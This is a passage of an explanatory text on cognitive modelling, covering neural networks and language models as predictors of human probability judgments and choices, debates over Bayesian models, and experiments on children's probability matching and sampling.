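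In the game with the lights, such a plot could distinguish two players who follow different rules, even if they predict green equally often. Suppose a network's single unit holds the probability *p* that a player predicts green. If the player follows Estes's rule with θ = 0.1, a green light raises *p* from 0.5 to 0.55 but only from 0.9 to 0.91, so a plot of the change against *p* is a straight line that reaches zero at *p* = 1. If the player uses win-stay, lose-shift, a green light takes *p* to 1 from any starting point.

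A player who thinks that red is due after several greens has to keep track of at least one more number, because the next prediction also depends on the length of the run. The size of the smallest network that predicts a player well is therefore a clue to how much the player keeps track of. The method is narrower than Centaur because each network covers one task, but a psychologist can compare the resulting network with a known learning rule.

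In *Setting up for failure*, Radmard, Bays and Lengyel (2025) look for mechanisms in the brain by training recurrent networks to reproduce the typical errors of people and animals, as well as their correct responses. Activity inside the trained networks matched some features of recordings from macaque brains, a check on the mechanism that choices alone cannot provide.

### A network trained on arithmetic

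None of these networks can show where people's habits come from, because the habits are already in the training data. In *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) removed human choices from the main part of the training. They trained a small language model, with about 10 million parameters, on a million equations such as 0.5 × 100 = 50. These are the calculations needed to work out the expected value of a gamble.

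For realism, the spread of probabilities came from English phrases that describe chance, and the spread of values came from debits to British bank accounts. The distribution of probabilities, which has a β of 0.27, also appears in work on the Bayesian sampler. About 60% of its probabilities lie below 0.1 or above 0.9, compared with 20% if all probabilities were equally common.

The trained network makes no choices, so Zhu, Yan and Griffiths used logistic regression on the activity each gamble produced in its last layer to predict how often people chose that gamble. This step does use human choices, and it has up to 960 adjustable weights. The smaller of their two sets of gambles contains only 270 problems, so the results on problems kept out of the fitting are more trustworthy. The table shows how much of the variation in people's choices each version explained on those problems.

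| Training of the network | Gambles from Peterson and colleagues | Smaller set of gambles |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, realistic numbers | 57.7% | 51.7% |
| Arithmetic, evenly spread numbers | 56.4% | 46.3% |
| Realistic numbers, scrambled answers | 38.5% | 33.6% |
| Evenly spread numbers, scrambled answers | 38.5% | 21.9% |
| No training | 33.1% | 23.5% |
| Separate network trained directly on the choices | 62.3% | 50.3% |

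The network trained on evenly spread numbers is the control for the claim that realistic experience matters. Its result was only 1.3 percentage points lower on the larger set, and the 5.4-point difference on the smaller set is within the margin of error. Scrambling the answers, which gave each one a 50% chance of having the wrong sign, lowered the result by about 18 or 19 points on the larger set. Learning correct arithmetic therefore mattered far more for predicting choices than a realistic mix of numbers did, although the researchers emphasize the realistic mix.

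The network's internal activity is better evidence that realistic numbers matter. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths reduced the activity for each probability to a single number and compared the results with prospect theory's weighting function. The best-fitting curve maps 10% to 19% and 90% to 68%, close to the curve usually found in people. The distortions were less human-like in networks trained differently. Most of the probabilities the network was trained on were near 0 or 1, and it came to represent those in the middle as more alike.

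The regression can compensate for the shape of this curve, which may be why the distortion made little difference to the predictions. Having the network itself choose, without a fitted regression, would test more directly whether realistic experience produces human-like choices.

The last row of the table is the researchers' estimate of the ceiling, but it is only a rough one. For another of their data sets, on choices between smaller payments now and larger ones later, a regression on the activity of a large language model explained 89.9% of the variation, more than the 84.9% explained by the network trained on choices.

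### Probability judgments in language models

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked four language models about 24 pairs of future events. For one pair, they asked how likely a random day in England in 2025 was to be icy, snowy, both, or either. They then combined the models' answers in the same ways Costello and Watts had combined people's answers. Under probability theory, each combination should equal zero.

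The models, which included GPT-4 and the largest version of LLaMA-2, erred much as people do. Combinations of their judgments with as many positive as negative terms were close to zero. Those with one extra positive term were too high, and those with two extra were further off. When the researchers repeated a question, the answers varied most for probabilities near 50%. The larger model in each family was more coherent than the smaller one, though none was fully coherent.

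Zhu and Griffiths favour an explanation based on the Bayesian sampler, arguing that learning to predict the next word can amount to a form of Bayesian inference. They accept that the results do not distinguish this model from Costello and Watts's account of misreading. They also point out that a model that answered 50% to every question would produce the same pattern in the combinations, which weakens the evidence further. The pattern shows a pull towards the middle of the scale but does not show what causes it. A language model could even have learned it from the probabilities that people write down.

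More recent models are still incoherent, but some only slightly. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven of them on the law of total probability. In one kind of problem, Potash gave a model the track record of a news source and asked separately how likely a report was to be true, how likely the source was to be careful, and how likely the report was to be true if the source was careful or careless. The other answers imply an answer to the first question. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the direct and implied answers differed by less than 2 percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies that remained when Potash reworded the questions.

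Potash found that these errors differed from problem to problem, and that the models' small overall leanings went in opposite directions. These findings don't rule out a human-like pull towards 50%, which would also produce errors in both directions. Suppose that a source is careful with a probability of 90%, and that its report is true with a probability of 10% if it is careful and 50% if it is careless. The correct probability that the report is true is 14%. If every answer moves a fifth of the way towards 50%, the direct answer is 21% and the answer implied by the other three is 24%. If the 10% and 50% are swapped, the correct answer is 46%, the direct answer is 47% and the implied answer is 44%. To detect the pull, a researcher would have to sort the problems by the direction of the error it would cause.

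Later training also complicates the comparison between language models and people. Developers first train a model to predict text, then adjust it to follow requests and reason correctly. Binz and colleagues (2026) found that these adjustments consistently made models worse at predicting human responses. The gap was wider in newer models and among the largest for reasoning tasks. A chat model's coherent reasoning may come from this later training, so it is not evidence that text alone teaches coherent probabilities. Researchers who want to know what text teaches should test models before that stage.

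## What a good fit can establish

In *How persuasive is a good fit?* (2000), Roberts and Pashler argued that a good fit alone is not enough reason to believe a model. When a model closely reproduces people's answers, readers also need to know how flexible the model is, how precise the data are and how likely other results were. The fit provides no support if the model could have fitted any plausible result, and little if the data are too noisy to rule out the results that the model excludes.

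NPLS shows both problems. If the modeller is free to set the damping factor β, the model can pick the better of two jars at any rate from 50% to nearly 100%, so a 75% success rate on one pair cannot count against it. The infant data also barely constrain β. For jars of 75% and 25%, 18 successes among 24 infants are compatible with any β from about 0.2 to 4.4. Over that range, the model goes from choosing almost at random to picking the better jar 90% of the time.

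Gluck and Bower's second experiment was a better test. Once they had decided how to code the symptoms, their network had no settings they could adjust to fit the students' estimates. The estimate for symptom 1 could have stayed the same, but it fell, as the network predicted. In *Strong theory testing using the prior predictive and the data prior*, Vanpaemel (2020) calls this kind of test strong because the theory could plausibly have failed it.

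A failed test does not always refute a theory, because every test relies on extra assumptions. Robinson, Williams and colleagues give the example of people who do worse at a game after drinking coffee, in *A case study on the challenges of theory testing in psychology*. Coffee may still make them more alert if it also makes them jittery and the game is a poor measure of alertness. A defender of NPLS could similarly blame the failed replication with plastic eggs on infants who did not want the eggs. The blog post *ok i reread that classic paper by paul meehl and* (2026) argues that even strong models such as prospect theory are oversimplified guides to thinking, which nobody should expect to fit reality. A misfit is then a reason to revise the model, but the revised model needs testing on new data.

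### Reproducing behaviour and explaining it

In 1991 the psychologist Michael McCloskey argued that a network which reproduces a behaviour is not yet a theory of it. A researcher might train a network to read words aloud much as people do, but be unable to say what it had learned or which of its features mattered. The researcher would then have two systems to explain instead of one. McCloskey suggested using networks the way biologists use animal models, which are easier to examine than the system of real interest.

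This objection is weak against the smallest networks. The network for two jars has only two weights, and simple algebra explains its outputs. The objection is much stronger against Centaur, which has 70 billion parameters. Even a complete understanding of a network explains people only if there is separate evidence that people work in the same way.

Shultz and Nobandegani ask only whether their mechanism is sufficient. This standard goes back to Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence, who wanted psychological theories to specify processes that could perform the task. A model that meets it refutes a claim of impossibility. If someone argues, for example, that babies could not learn proportions without an explicit division step, a working network without that step is a good answer.

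To show that the mechanism is necessary, the modellers would have to rule out every alternative, and there are several. A baby who remembered individual objects, or imagined a single draw from each jar, could also favour the better jar. Sufficiency also depends on the conditions, so a network that needs 1,650 training examples has not been shown to work with only a few seconds of looking.

A mechanism's failure to produce a behaviour can be more informative than its success. A plain delta-rule network, for example, cannot produce the inverse base-rate effect at any learning rate, so it cannot fully explain that effect.

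### The dispute over Bayesian models

Kharratzadeh and Shultz presented their network partly as an answer to critics of Bayesian models. One complaint, made by Matt Jones and Bradley Love in a 2011 article, was that these models explain behaviour from rational principles alone, without reference to psychological or neural processes. The article's abstract appears in *How good are Bayesian models of cognition?* (2011).

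Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, reply with a comparison to bird flight. Aerodynamics explains what a wing has to do, anatomy explains how bone and muscle do it, and neither explanation replaces the other. They add that a correct account of the mechanism may well fit the data better, because it can also capture errors that the mechanism causes.

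Another complaint was that modellers choose their assumptions after seeing the data. *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (Bowers and Davis, 2012) illustrated this with a model of why objects seem to move more slowly at low contrast. Its designers assumed that people expect slow movement and rely more on this expectation when they see poorly, but acknowledged having no direct evidence for the expectation. Later experiments found that fast objects can seem faster at low contrast. One of the designers, writing with another colleague, said the Bayesian model could fit such a result if the prior probability rose again at high speeds.

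Griffiths and colleagues answer that a particular Bayesian model can be wrong even if the general approach cannot. They also argue that neural networks are at least as flexible, since modellers choose the architecture, the learning algorithm, the starting weights and the training set. In NPLS, for example, modellers also choose β, the score threshold and the stopping rule. Bowers and Davis (2012), in *Is That What Bayesians Believe?*, take the reply to mean that most researchers use Bayesian models only as tools and don't claim that the mind computes in a Bayesian way.

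As an example of well-constrained assumptions, Griffiths and colleagues cite a study that took its priors from records of real events. In one question, people learned that a film had earned $10 million so far and predicted its total earnings. Marcus and Davis (2013), in *How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?*, object that the model also relied on the assumption that people were equally likely to hear about a film at any point in its earnings. But *The Dark Knight* took $158 million in its first three days, so nobody would have heard that it had earned $10 million. Marcus and Davis argue that under a more realistic assumption, people's predictions would have been too high rather than optimal.

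Marcus and Davis also suspect that researchers selectively report tasks on which their models succeed. People's judgments of the stability of towers of blocks were much like those of a model that applies Newton's laws to slightly inaccurate perceptions of the blocks. When they applied the model to weights on a balance beam, it predicted almost no mistakes, but children and many adults often make them, for example by counting the weights and ignoring their distance from the centre.

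A third example concerns the rule for choosing between words. In a study of communication, participants divided $100 between the words they might use to pick out a blue circle. "Blue" applied to two of the objects in view and "circle" to only one. A speaker who uses words in proportion to how specific they are would say "circle" two thirds of the time, while one who always uses the best word would say it every time. Participants put 67% of the money on "circle". This fits the proportional rule well, but that rule is not optimal, so the fit cannot show that people are optimal. Marcus and Davis add that asking people to divide their money discourages all-or-nothing answers.

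Networks trained on frequency data settle part of this dispute because they can learn the probabilities that go into Bayes' rule, and the training record limits what those probabilities can be. If 25 of every 100 patients have the rare disease, a modeller cannot simply choose a base rate of 40%. But the modeller still decides what the inputs represent and how an estimate becomes a choice. Crupi and Calzavarini (2023), who are also critical of the Bayesian programme, tentatively conclude that researchers can still pursue a suitably modified version of it.

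### When each person answers once

Eberhardt and Danks's *Confirmation in the Cognitive Sciences* (2011) questions the usual way of testing Bayesian models. It discusses an experiment in which children heard a story about a deer that developed itchy spots. Every day the deer ran through cattails and did one other thing, which varied. At the end, each child chose one cause of the spots. The researchers compared the share of children who chose each cause with the posterior probability that a Bayesian model assigned to it, and found a correlation of 0.85 across the study's conditions.

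Eberhardt and Danks point out that four common claims about such experiments cannot all be true:

1. People learn and reason by Bayes' rule.
2. They choose the option with the highest expected value, given their beliefs.
3. The experiment gives everyone the same prior beliefs and the same interest in each answer.
4. The spread of answers across the group matches the model's posterior.

If the posterior probabilities of three hypotheses are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the first three claims imply that everyone will choose the third hypothesis, while the fourth implies that only 40% will.

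One way out is to give up the third claim and let people's beliefs differ. Eberhardt and Danks expect this to reproduce the match only in special cases, but one such case is quite ordinary. Suppose there are two hypotheses, and people's prior probabilities for the first are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Everyone then sees evidence that is four times as likely under the first hypothesis as under the second. Bayes' rule raises a prior of 0.2 to 0.5, so the 80% of people who started above 0.2 now choose the first hypothesis. A single Bayesian who started at 0.5 would reach a posterior of 0.8, which matches the group's choices, although each member simply chose the more likely hypothesis and few have a posterior near 0.8. The match holds for any strength of evidence.

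Eberhardt and Danks also consider smaller differences between people, using a 1974 theory by the economist Daniel McFadden. In this account, everyone in the group has the same underlying probabilities, but each person's assessment deviates from them at random, and each chooses the answer that looks best. The most popular answer is then the most probable one. Eberhardt and Danks did not know whether any plausible deviations would make the share of people choosing each answer exactly match its probability.

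One mathematical explanation is that people compare the logarithms of the probabilities with some random error. If each logarithm has an independent error from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) with a scale of 1, the share choosing each answer equals its probability. But a typical error would multiply or divide a probability by about 3.6, so this explanation requires more disagreement than a well-controlled experiment should allow.

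The other option is to give up the second claim and accept that each person chooses at random in proportion to the posterior. Eberhardt and Danks reply that this makes people rational learners who then waste what they have learned. It would also be odd if people could do difficult Bayesian calculations but fail at the simple step of picking the largest result.

Matching can make sense when two animals compete for food. Suppose the food is at place X with a probability of 75% and at place Y otherwise, and an animal gets it only if its competitor went to the other place. If the competitor goes to X 75% of the time, going to X succeeds with a probability of 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.19, and going to Y with a probability of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.19. When both animals match, neither can do better by changing its behaviour. This reason for matching doesn't apply to children identifying the cause of a deer's spots,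 because a child who answers correctly takes nothing away from the others.

### Matching as a sign of sampling

Matching seems less odd to those who interpret it as sampling, because a person who draws one hypothesis at random never works out the full list of probabilities and so can't pick the largest. Bonawitz, Denison and colleagues (2014) argue in *Probabilistic models, learning algorithms, and response variability* that such sampling could explain why children's answers vary. This defence doesn't apply to NPLS, because its network does produce a probability for each jar.

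In *Rational variability in children's causal inferences*, Denison, Bonawitz and colleagues (2012) tested the idea with four- and five-year-olds. Each child helped to count 20 red blocks and 5 blue ones, which the experimenter poured into a bag. She then knocked the bag over next to a toy, pretending it was an accident. The toy lit up, and she asked which colour of block had fallen in and started it. Of 40 children, 28 (70%) said red.

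The children made two more guesses, each about a new accident. Half made all three guesses in one session, and the other half made them a week apart. If each guess were an independent sample from the bag, the chance of saying red would be the same whatever the child had said before.

| Previous guess | Next guess was red, same session | Next guess was red, a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 4 of 21 | 21 of 28 |
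| Blue | 18 of 19 | 4 of 12 |

Neither group behaved as independent sampling predicts. In a single session, the children switched colours 35 times out of 40, while independent samples would differ only 32% of the time. Denison and colleagues suggest that children may take a repeated question as a hint to change their answer. The children may also have felt that the other colour was due to come up.

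The children tended to repeat their answers when the guesses were a week apart. Their answers came close to the expected pattern only when the researchers excluded two children who had said blue all three times. The delay reduced the dependence between guesses, as the sampling account predicts. But the switching within a single session is hard to reconcile with models based on a short random walk, in which successive samples tend to be alike.

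Another experiment separated the probability of a colour from its overall frequency. One bag held 14 red blocks and 6 blue, and a second held only 2 blue. The experimenter shuffled the bags, picked one apparently at random and tipped it so that a block fell out. Across both bags, 36% of the blocks were blue, but the chance that a blue one fell out was ½ × 0.3 + ½ × 1 = 65%. Children guessed blue on 26 of 38 trials, or 68%. When all the blocks were in one bag, children guessed red on 24 of 36 trials, or 67%.

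A network that learned only the overall frequencies would get the two-bag case wrong. A child could get it right without calculating anything, by imagining one bag and then one block from it. But a child might also have preferred blue without any such sampling, because blue was in both bags, and the single-bag condition cannot exclude that explanation.

A learner who samples hypotheses can keep one as new evidence arrives instead of drawing a new one each time. In what Bonawitz and colleagues call "win-stay, lose-shift", the learner becomes more likely to replace its hypothesis as the evidence against it grows. Despite the name, the learner may keep a hypothesis that the evidence only partly supports. In one version, it keeps the hypothesis with a probability equal to the likelihood of the new evidence under that hypothesis, and otherwise draws a new one from the posterior.

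Suppose 100 such learners are evenly divided between two hypotheses, and the new evidence has a probability of 0.8 under the first and 0.2 under the second. Then 40 of the 50 learners who hold the first hypothesis keep it, and 10 of the 50 who hold the second keep it. The remaining 50 draw again from a posterior of 80% and 20%, which adds 40 to the first group and 10 to the second. The totals are 80 and 20, as Bayes' rule requires.

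The group's answers therefore cannot distinguish this learner from one who takes a fresh sample every time, but the order of each person's answers can. A win-stay, lose-shift learner who held the first hypothesis has a 96% chance of giving that hypothesis next, compared with 64% for one who held the second. For a learner who samples afresh, both figures are 80%. In another study, preschoolers and adults showed the kind of dependencies between successive answers that win-stay, lose-shift predicts. Most research on causal learning cannot detect these dependencies because, as Bonawitz (2014) notes, it only relates the total evidence to people's final answers.

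### Tests beyond a good fit

The simplest safeguard is to compare a model with a simple alternative. For example, a constant guess did better than NPLS on the infants' choices of cup. In the block experiments, the alternative was "noisy maximizing", in which some children guess at random and the rest always name the most common colour. It predicts the same success rate however many blocks have that colour. The actual rate fell from 84% when 95% of the blocks had the most common colour to 70% when 80% did and 60% when 75% did.

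Denison and colleagues compared noisy maximizing with a model in which some children guess and the rest match. Each model had one adjustable setting, the share of children who guess, which fit best at 58% for maximizing and 30% for matching. The observed answers were about four times as probable under matching, which is only weak evidence for it.

Predicting results in new conditions is a harder test, because the modeller cannot readjust the settings. Denison and colleagues kept the same shares of guessers for an experiment with three colours. Children named the majority colour 72% of the time when it made up 82% of the blocks, and 48% when it made up 64%. According to the published figures, these answers were about 80 times as probable under matching as under noisy maximizing.

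Those figures are wrong because they correspond to a guesser who names the majority colour half the time. With three colours, a guesser would do so only a third of the time. Correcting this lowers the advantage of matching to about 11 to 1. Denison and colleagues also argued that matching was more robust because the best-fitting share of guessers under noisy maximizing rose from 58% to 80% in the new experiment. With the correction, it rises only to 60%, so that argument fails. The evidence still favours matching, because noisy maximizing cannot explain why the children's success fell from 72% to 48%.

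Model recovery checks whether an experiment could identify the right model. The researcher simulates data from one model, fits all the candidates to those data and counts how often the wrong one fits best. The first comparison of matching and noisy maximizing had groups of 25, 40 and 25 children. If the children matched and 30% of them guessed, noisy maximizing would fit better in about 28% of simulated experiments. If they were noisy maximizers, matching would fit better in about 30%. Reducing both error rates to 5% would take roughly 900 children.

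Some models cannot be told apart however many people take part. Suppose that 80% of children firmly believe the block was red and 20% firmly believe it was blue. If each child answers once, the answers look exactly as they would if every child sampled from a posterior that gave red a probability of 80%. Asking each child twice would help, because children with firm beliefs would always repeat their answer, while children who sampled independently each time would repeat it only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time.

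In the group that guessed a week apart, 8 of 20 children changed their answer at least once, so fixed beliefs cannot be the whole explanation. Three answers are too few to fit a model to each child, and collecting more is difficult because most children switched when asked again immediately. Experiments on movement allow many more trials. Eberhardt and Danks mention work by Konrad Körding and Daniel Wolpert that modelled each learner's prior and inferences separately, but they leave open how strongly such analyses support Bayesian models.
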